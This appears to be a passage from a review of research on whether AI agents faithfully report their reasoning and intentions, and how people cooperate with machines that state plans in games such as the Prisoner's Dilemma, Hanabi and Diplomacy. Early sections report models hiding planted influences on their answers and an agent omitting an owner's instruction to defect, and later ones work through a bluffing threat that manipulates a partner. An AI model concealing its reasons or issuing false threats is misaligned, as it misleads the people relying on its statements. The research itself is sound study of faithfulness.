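Researchers can also change a model's reasoning to test whether it affects the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes experiments that planted sentences such as "I should avoid Lincoln" in a model's reasoning, as if the model had written them. The models mostly followed these sentences, which shows that the reasoning shaped their answers, but they seldom disclosed this influence when asked to explain themselves. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the planted thought in 35.3% of cases when it was plausible and in 5.1% when it was extreme. For the small model Qwen3-8B, the figures were 14.2% and 1.0%. A model's later explanation can therefore be much less faithful than the reasoning it wrote before answering.

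Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A network does many things in parallel, so any account in sentences has to leave most of them out. In some of the models they studied, more than half of the reasoning that failed a hint test was faithful by other measures. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that the hidden information often nudges the reasoning along the way, so the reasoning isn't purely an excuse invented afterwards, and that the model may leave the information out because mentioning it would not help to solve the problem.

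This is a fair defence of much written reasoning, but it works less well for stated intentions, because the missing factor may decide what the agent does next. For example, an agent might truthfully write that it is cooperating because cooperation benefits both players, but leave out its owner's instruction to defect once it is 20 points ahead. The statement is incomplete rather than false, but the partner will still wrongly expect cooperation when the agent reaches that lead.

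### People and GPT-5.2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma

A repeated game offers a more direct test of whether an agent does what it announces. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, ran one between March and June 2026 with 234 participants at two British universities. Mutual cooperation paid 30 points each and mutual defection 17. A player who defected against a cooperator got 37 points, and the cooperator got nothing. After every round, the game continued with a probability of 80%. Each participant played seven such games under one of four conditions:

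| Partner | Chat | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 54 |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round of each game | 72 |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 54 |
| Another participant | Before every round | 54 |

Participants knew whether their partner was an AI, and the AI started each game with no memory of earlier ones. A single chat before the game raised people's cooperation with the AI from 49% of rounds to 84%.

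To find out which strategies the players were following, Anwar and Georgalos worked backwards from their choices. They considered six well-known strategies, each of which prescribes a move for every round. A player is assumed to follow one of them but to make a mistake with probability γ (gamma). If a strategy correctly predicts m of a player's n moves, the probability of the player's record under that strategy is

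(1 − γ)ᵐ γⁿ⁻ᵐ.

The method then looks for the mix of strategies, and the value of γ, that make all the players' records most probable.

Suppose a player cooperates in nine rounds out of ten, and defects only in the round after the partner's single defection. Tit for tat predicts all ten moves, so with γ at 0.1 its likelihood is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Always cooperating gets one move wrong, so its likelihood is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.04. The record is therefore nine times more likely under tit for tat. But if the partner never defects and the player always cooperates, both strategies predict every move and the method can't distinguish them.

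### What each side said and what it did

Anwar and Georgalos also wrote a program that sorted the chat messages by the rule they stated. On new messages, its labels matched the final human labels 87% of the time, a higher rate than the two human coders' initial agreement with each other. The table covers games where the players could chat once beforehand. It compares stated rules, as percentages of the messages, with estimated strategies, as percentages of the players.

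| Rule | AI, stated | AI, estimated | People, stated | People, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 51 | 47 | 4 | 8 |
| Punish one defection for ever | 17 | 43 | 4 | 56 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 5 | 7 | 14 |
| Punish for two rounds | 1 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Repeat a move that paid well, otherwise switch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A conditional rule without details | 28 | – | 7 | – |
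| No rule | 2 | – | 79 | – |

The AI nearly always stated a rule, usually of the same general kind as the one it seemed to follow. It was less clear about how long it would punish. Permanent punishment accounts for 43% of the estimates but only 17% of the messages. Some of this gap comes from the sorting program, which put a third of the test messages threatening permanent punishment under "conditional rule without details".

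People mostly did not state their rule. According to the estimates, more than half of them used permanent punishment, but only 4% of their messages announced it. When people chatted with each other before every round, tit for tat was the most common estimated strategy, at 40%, but nobody stated it.

These comparisons need some caution because only rounds that follow a defection help to distinguish most of the strategies, and those made up about 16% of the rounds when people could chat with the AI. As in the earlier problem of the unused threat, many of the people listed under permanent punishment may never have had occasion to punish anyone, and may have had no plan for doing so.

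With chat before every round, players who promised to cooperate if their partner did kept that promise in 98% of the cases where the condition held. Players carried out threats less often, defecting in only half of the 108 cases where they had threatened punishment and their partner had defected in the previous round.

Anwar and Georgalos conclude that the participants keep their promises but carry out only about half of their threats. That figure combines people and the AI, but their breakdown by speaker implies that the AI made about 544 of the 558 threats. Even if all 14 threats by people were among the 108 cases, the AI must have carried out between 43% and 57% of its own, so the combined figure mainly reflects the AI's behavior.

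Some of these threats may not have been bluffs, because the test seems to include messages written after the partner had already defected. If the AI wrote "let's start again, but I'll defect if you do that once more" and then cooperated, it kept its word, but the test would count this as a failure to punish. When it couldn't chat, the AI almost always punished a defection.

The games without chat also bear on faithfulness. The best estimate is that the AI played tit for tat in 90% of them, and nearly half of those rounds followed a defection, so the estimate rests on more evidence. The AI evidently tends to reciprocate whether or not it has announced that it will. An announcement becomes part of the text from which the AI chooses its later moves, so it may strengthen the tendency it describes. The experiment can't separate the announcement's effect from the existing tendency, and it doesn't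 show what inside the network produces the moves.

### People misreport their reasons too

One objection to all these tests is that people would also do badly on them. An employer who prefers graduates of her own university may sincerely believe that she hired one for his experience. The Diplomacy players knowingly sent 318 lies, and most of the people who played the Prisoner's Dilemma never described the strategy they seemed to follow. If people can make and keep agreements despite this, it may be unfair to ask more of a machine.

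The objection does justify incomplete explanations, since nobody expects a human partner to list everything that influenced a decision, and a machine that reported every influence would be impossible to follow. It also justifies some changes of plan, because people drop their intentions when circumstances change, and a partner can reasonably ask only for a warning.

People have a lifetime of practice with the ways other people mislead, but not with the ways networks do. They know that a seller will praise the goods and that a friend may hide a selfish motive behind a kind one, so they discount what they hear. Few users would guess that a model is less likely to admit tailoring its advice to their politics when it learned their views from their email than when they described them directly. Copies of one model may also give the same misleading explanation to millions of users, whereas one person's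 bad habits affect a limited circle.

The excuse is also weaker because people can't do much about the limits of their self-knowledge, while engineers can choose to build an agent like S# or CICERO, whose plan is written down for others to check. Even without a written plan, engineers can run the same network with and without a hint, or compare its reasoning with what a natural language autoencoder finds in its activations. Nobody can rerun an employer's decision with only the university on the application changed and everything else, including the employer's memory, the same.

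## What people do when a machine states its intentions

Even a faithful statement of a machine's intentions may make no difference to the person who hears it. Games are a good way to test whether it does, because researchers can let a program speak to some partners but not others and compare the results.

### Cooperation with and without talk

In Crandall and colleagues' first study, people played four repeated games of at least 50 rounds each, without exchanging messages. Their partners were other people, S++ or an older learning algorithm. Pairs made up of a person and S++ reached the mutually cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds, and people did not cooperate consistently with each other either. S++ did about as well against people as people did against each other, so it wasn't a weak player. *Learning in Repeated Games* (Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues, 2014) describes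 what seems to be the same study. The 58 participants, nearly all graduate students and postdocs, did not know who or what they were playing, and earned between $5 and $15 depending on their points.

The final study had 66 volunteers and three games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, and the Alternator Game, in which players do best by taking turns at the larger payoff. The computer again hid the partner's identity. In some conditions both players could send messages from a fixed list before each round, which doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Two copies of S++ that exchanged no messages cooperated about as often as these pairs did, so the messages seem to have provided something that people needed and the algorithm didn't.

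Afterwards, participants who could exchange messages with their partner rated its intelligence, the clarity of its intentions and the usefulness of its messages. Crandall and colleagues found no significant difference between S# and human partners on any of these ratings, and S# passed for human about as often as people did. But a study of this size could easily have missed a moderate difference.

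Clarity ratings also measure only how well people feel they understand the machine. Someone can find "cooperate or I'll punish you" perfectly clear and still be wrong about what the machine will do after a player cheats. A stricter test would stop the game, ask people what the machine will do next in several situations, and compare their answers with what it does.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from S#'s own messages, since people could talk too and S# acted on what they proposed. The Block Game offers some evidence that a machine may gain from sending messages even if it ignores the ones it receives. Crandall and colleagues used an early version of S# in that game, which sent messages but ignored its partner's, and it still earned substantially more when playing with people than it did without talk.

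### Friendly, rude, factual or silent

Oudah and colleagues varied the words a program used while keeping the program itself the same. They recruited 96 people in Abu Dhabi, half of whom played with S# and half with EEE#, which is the expert algorithm EEE with the same ability to talk. Each person played four games of 50 rounds, against a different persona each time, without knowing whether the partner was human. A synthetic voice read the messages aloud.

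Three of the personas were the friendly, insulting and factual ones described earlier. The fourth was Thumper, named after the rabbit in *Bambi* who learns to say nothing if he can't say something nice. Thumper took account of its partner's proposals but never spoke. The other three proposed plans in identical words and differed mainly in tone. Before punishing a cheat, for example, the factual persona said "I will punish u for this", while the friendly one promised that cooperation would resume after the penalty.

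All three talking personas, even the insulting one, won more cooperation and more points than Thumper. Thumper could listen too, so this comparison isolates the effect of speaking, but not the effect of stating intentions, since the personas also commented on what had happened. The friendly and factual personas hardly differed on any measure, including how much people liked them, so warmth seems to add little to a plain statement.

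In a second study, 48 people in Utah played against the friendly version of S# and three reduced versions, one friendly, one insulting and one silent, that could neither state plans nor understand proposals. The full version got the most cooperation and points. Players also liked it best and found its intentions the clearest. The reduced friendly version did no better than the silent one.

This is good evidence that people respond to something more than pleasant manners. But Oudah and colleagues removed the agent's speaking and listening together. Someone who proposes taking turns and is ignored may give up on cooperating for that reason alone. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to test one version that announces its plans but ignores proposals, and another that acts on proposals but never announces a plan. Thumper is close to the second version, and its poor results suggest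 that listening is not enough by itself.

### When people know it is a machine

People in these studies did not know whether they were facing a machine. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) tested what happens when people think they know. The researchers recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, about half of them with another person and half with S++. In each group, roughly half were told the truth about their partner and the rest were misinformed. Nobody could send messages.

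People cooperated in 46% of rounds with S++ and 41% with other people. But believing that their partner was a machine lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which more than cancelled this advantage. This belief made no clear difference in the first round. In the next two rounds, people who thought their partner was a machine cooperated less, whatever the partner had done so far.

This suspicion was partly self-fulfilling, because the aspiration level of S++ fell further against people who knew it was a machine, which made S++ less likely to try for mutual cooperation. The researchers told another 190 people that players do better if they treat the machine like a human, but these people behaved much like those who had not received the advice.

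Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues ask whether society might therefore let machines hide that they are machines. They point out that a machine can't ask its partner's permission, because asking would reveal that it is a machine, so people would have to agree on a policy in advance.

However, S++ was silent in this experiment. In the study by Anwar and Georgalos, people knew they were playing with an AI, and a single chat before each game still made them cooperate far more. The two results are hard to compare, because the later study used a different machine and different payoffs, and by 2026 people were far more used to talking to AI. But they suggest that a machine may be able to disclose that it is a machine and regain the lost cooperation by saying what it will do. If so, there is much less reason to hide that it is a machine.

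### A partner that people can't read

In the card game Hanabi, players cannot state their intentions in words. They work together to build five piles of cards in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. Each player sees the other's cards but not their own, and can communicate only through a limited number of hints about colours and numbers. People therefore have to work out a partner's intentions from its hints and moves.

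In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with each of two artificial partners. SmartBot follows rules written by a programmer. Other-Play is a neural network trained to cooperate with partners it has not trained with, and the researchers expected people to prefer it and score higher with it. The players did not know which partner was which.

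Players' scores with SmartBot and the network did not differ significantly, but they preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better, felt better understood by it, and thought it the more reliable and skilful player. They were divided only on mental effort. Experienced players rated the network most harshly, while novices rated it about the same as SmartBot. The three players who had reached 24 points with the network still gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. One of them had scored 70 points in three games with the network and 35 with SmartBot.

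A frustrated player said of the network, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Part of the trouble may be that the network follows private conventions. Siu and colleagues note that some networks trained in this way use a hint about colour to mean that they will discard their fifth card. The hint is a stated intention of a sort, but a human partner couldn't be expected to understand it without long observation.

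A later experiment found a similar pattern. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, had 94 students play Hanabi with a person, a rule-based agent modelled on human play, and a learned agent. The students rated how cooperative each partner seemed on a scale from 1 to 6, and the averages were 4.1 for the person, 3.7 for the rule-based agent and 2.4 for the learned agent. They were told whether each partner was human before they rated it, which may have raised the person's rating but can't easily explain the gap between the two artificial partners. A better explanation is that the learned agent had trained only with the rule-based agent, and the researchers expected it to play worse with anyone else. Its low rating may therefore reflect poor play as well as moves that were hard to understand.

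The largest experiment suggests that the division between rules and networks is too crude to explain which partners people prefer. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports on 241 people who played with a selection of eight agents, some rule-based and some learned. The team's final score only weakly predicted which partners people liked. Better predictors included how varied an agent's actions were, how well it played with other programs, and how often it made plainly good moves or plainly bad ones, such as discarding a card known to be playable. A network might therefore become a more welcome partner by avoiding moves that look senseless, even if it explains nothing.

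These results support the idea behind the 2018 claim, that people value a partner whose behaviour they can follow. They don't show that people need a short description, because nobody in these experiments received one.

### Watching a cook's next step

Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023), in *Trusting Artificial Agents*, tested the effect of stated intentions more directly. They had 60 people play the kitchen game Overcooked with an agent run by a simple planning algorithm. For half the players, the screen also showed the agent's intentions at three levels: its overall goal, current step and next movement. Everyone played 50 missions of 50 seconds each.

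The players who saw the intentions trusted the agent more and credited it with more of the team's work. Le Guillou and colleagues treat this credit as a sign that players were willing to hand over control, though the players never had to decide whether to do so. Scores did not differ significantly between the groups. The players who saw the intentions pressed fewer keys but performed about as many useful actions, such as picking up an onion, so they may have wasted less effort.

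The extra trust wasn't obviously deserved, because making the agent's intentions easier to see did not make it better at cooking. Teams tended to score higher when the person did more and lower when the agent contributed more, which suggests that people were better off acting for themselves than coordinating with it.

### Explaining a network's advice

*Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (Orner, Maksimov and colleagues, 2024) presents methods for explaining agents that, unlike the kitchen agent, may have no plan to display. These include a neural network that plays Diplomacy without messages and agents based on GPT-4. The methods simulate what is likely to happen after a move, without looking inside the agent, and report the results in three ways.

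The expected payoffs show how good the move is for every player. The program fixes the move, lets the other players choose theirs according to their own policies, and repeats this k times. For player j, it then computes

expected payoff = (1/k) Σ [Rⱼ + γVⱼ(s′)],

where Rⱼ is what player j gains at once, s′ is the resulting position, Vⱼ(s′) is an estimate of what j can expect from there, and γ makes later gains count for less. The sum runs over the k simulations.

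The likely replies are the moves that each of the other players chose most often in such simulations.

The program finds shared interests by running simulations in which no move is fixed and calculating the correlation between each pair of players' payoffs. Suppose Austria's payoffs in four simulations are 1, 2, 3 and 4, Turkey's are 2, 3, 4 and 5, and Italy's are 8, 6, 4 and 2. Austria's correlation is 1 with Turkey and −1 with Italy, so what is good for Austria is good for Turkey and bad for Italy. In tests on 30 Diplomacy positions, these correlations matched two human players' views of who was friendly or hostile much better than random guesses did.

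Orner and colleagues then showed the explanations to 23 Diplomacy players. Each player saw three positions, with a different kind of explanation for each. Every position came with two plans, one with a higher expected payoff. The table shows the share of players whose answers changed in the expected direction after they saw the explanation.

| Explanation | More willing to choose the better plan | Less willing to choose the worse plan | Felt they better understood the effect on friends and enemies |
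|---|---|---|---|
| Likely replies | 57% | 52% | 23% |
| Payoffs and shared interests | 65% | 43% | 36% |
| All three | 65% | 57% | 41% |

All of these changes were statistically significant except the 23%.

The second game was inspired by the Prisoner's Dilemma. Three GPT-4 agents try to avoid punishment for a robbery by talking in private and then declaring each other innocent or guilty. The researchers gave the agents personalities, such as a con artist or a trusting "simple-person". They asked 33 graduate students in computer science which of two messages an agent should send, then showed them the payoffs and shared interests. In 73% of cases the students moved towards the message with the higher expected payoff. In 59% their view of which other agent was more trustworthy shifted in the direction the explanation indicated, and in 30% they felt they better understood the messages' influence.

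The study left out the likely replies because they can mislead when the agents are language models. To find a typical reply, the program always took the most probable next token, which sometimes led to outcomes that were improbable when the models wrote with their usual randomness.

These results show that people follow the explanations, but not necessarily that they learn from them. A plan counts as "better" according to the same kind of estimates that the explanations report. Nobody saw a deliberately wrong explanation, so the study can't show whether people would have followed that too. The explanations also describe what a move is likely to lead to, not what made the network choose it. A network might attack Venice because the position resembles others in which attacking worked, without representing any enmity with Italy. This limitation comes from using a method that works on any agent,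 whatever is inside it.

The explanations are also meant for someone on the agent's side. Austria's ally might find a chart of Austria's friends and enemies useful, but so would a rival such as Italy.

### Explaining and persuading

A threat can explain, by making the listener's expectations more accurate, and also persuade, by getting the listener to act as the speaker wants. In the final study by Crandall and colleagues, S# sent significantly more threats and hateful messages than people did, while people sent more praise. We therefore can't attribute the increase in cooperation to better understanding alone.

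A small calculation shows how far the two can come apart. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5, cheating a cooperative partner brings 2 extra points. Two rounds of punishment then cost 4. If the partner believes that punishment will follow with probability q, the expected gain from cheating is

2 − 4q,

so cheating looks worthwhile whenever q is below one half.

Suppose an agent punishes 30% of cheats. If it says so, an attentive partner expects to gain 0.8 points by cheating and may well do it. If it says "I always punish", the partner expects to lose 2 points by cheating, so it cooperates. The lie produces more cooperation than the truth, but only the agent gains from it, because the partner gives up the 0.8 points that cheating would have brought on average. The partner never cheats, so it never discovers the lie, and it would probably rate the agent's intentions as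 very clear.

S#'s threats come from the same expert that does the punishing, so it doesn't work like this. But researchers could not distinguish it from an agent that does by using the usual measures of success. They would have to ask people what they expect the agent to do, before and after its message, and compare both answers with its behaviour. If a message makes people more cooperative but their predictions less accurate, it has manipulated them.

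### When a clear statement is false

In the kitchen experiment, seeing the agent's intentions made people trust it more, but the team scored no better. Le Guillou and colleagues did not test whether people would also trust invented intentions, but in a kitchen that trust would probably not last long. If the displayed intention is to fetch an onion and the agent walks to the tomatoes, the player sees the mismatch within seconds.

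Other statements are much harder to check. An agent may never have to carry out a threat, and a claim about its reasons, such as "I'm doing this for both of us", may fit every move it makes. People are most vulnerable to false statements of these kinds because they rarely see evidence that would correct their trust. Designers should therefore test an agent's threats by deliberately cheating it, and leave out claims about motives that nothing in the program supports.

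Leaving out expressions of feeling may make little difference. After punishing its partner, the friendly persona in Oudah and colleagues' study could say "I'm really sorry I had to do that", although nothing in the program corresponded to regret. The factual persona said "I punished u". The two personas earned about the same number of points and were about equally well liked.

### Exploiting an honest machine

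Crandall reported in BYU's *Let's make a deal* that about half of the people lied at some point, whereas S# is programmed not to lie. Crandall and colleagues estimate that two people who kept their promises, and kept cooperating once they had started, would have done nearly as well as two copies of S#. The estimate assumes that the rest of their behaviour would have stayed the same. Players who broke off cooperation almost always ended up with fewer points.

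S# protects itself by retaliating when a partner cheats. After a partner exploited it, it defected in the next round 76% of the time, compared with 27% for the more lenient EEE#, although both algorithms could announce plans and threats. People earned more points with EEE# than with S#, but EEE# itself earned fewer than S#. Even so, people judged EEE#'s character only slightly better, a difference that could be due to chance, and were not clearly more eager to play with it again.

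People may also be less reluctant to take advantage of a machine than of a person. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* describes an experiment in which only a small fraction of people gave up any of their own money to benefit a machine when no human received its earnings. An agent that plays on behalf of a person therefore has a good reason to say so.

An agent can be honest without disclosing everything. In the earlier example, 16 rounds of mutual defection were enough to make S++ consider a plan that gives it 1.5 points a round and its partner 4. If S++ announced this at the start of a long game, its partner would have a reason to hold out. Compared with mutual cooperation, the partner would lose 2 points in each of the 16 rounds, or 32 in all. If S++ then gave in, the partner would gain 1 extra point per round and come out ahead after 32 more rounds.

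An agent can be honest about what it will do next without revealing when it would give in, which people also keep private when they bargain over a house. But it is dishonest if it says "I will never accept less than half" when 16 bad rounds would make it accept less. It could truthfully say "I won't accept less than half now", which is nearly as useful.

### What to say, how much and when

People seem to benefit most from hearing the agent's rule before they start. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that a human–automation team did substantially better when the instructions explained simple features of the automation. Telling people the system's confidence on every trial did not help. That system assisted people and had no interests of its own, but the result is consistent with the effect of a single chat before the Prisoner's Dilemma. Once the agent has explained its rule, it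 needs to speak mainly when its plan changes or when its partner could misread its next move.

Giving people more detail doesn't always help them. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* discusses an earlier review of experiments in which showing operators more about how a system worked did not consistently improve their performance and may have added to their mental workload. The Diplomacy players rated the combination of all three explanations above the others on every quality except simplicity. Orner and colleagues showed them only one turn of likely moves because longer sequences are hard to follow. A sensible approach is to give the rule in a sentence or two and the figures to anyone who asks.

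A machine that proposes an efficient but risky plan should probably also say what happens to its partner if the plan fails, since that may be why the partner hesitates. Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020), in *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, studied a resource-sharing game in which the most efficient form of cooperation was risky. Without communication, pairs of robots often learned it, while pairs of people settled for something safer and less efficient, and mixed pairs frequently failed to cooperate at all. When they could communicate, pairs of people usually learned the efficient solution too.

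An opening message for the punishing strategy might read: "I'm a program playing for someone else. I'll cooperate as long as you do. If you defect, I'll defect until you've lost what you gained, which usually takes two rounds, and then cooperate again. I'll tell you before I change this plan." S# could already send most of this message. The last promise would require a design change, because S# stops sending messages to partners who keep ignoring its proposals.
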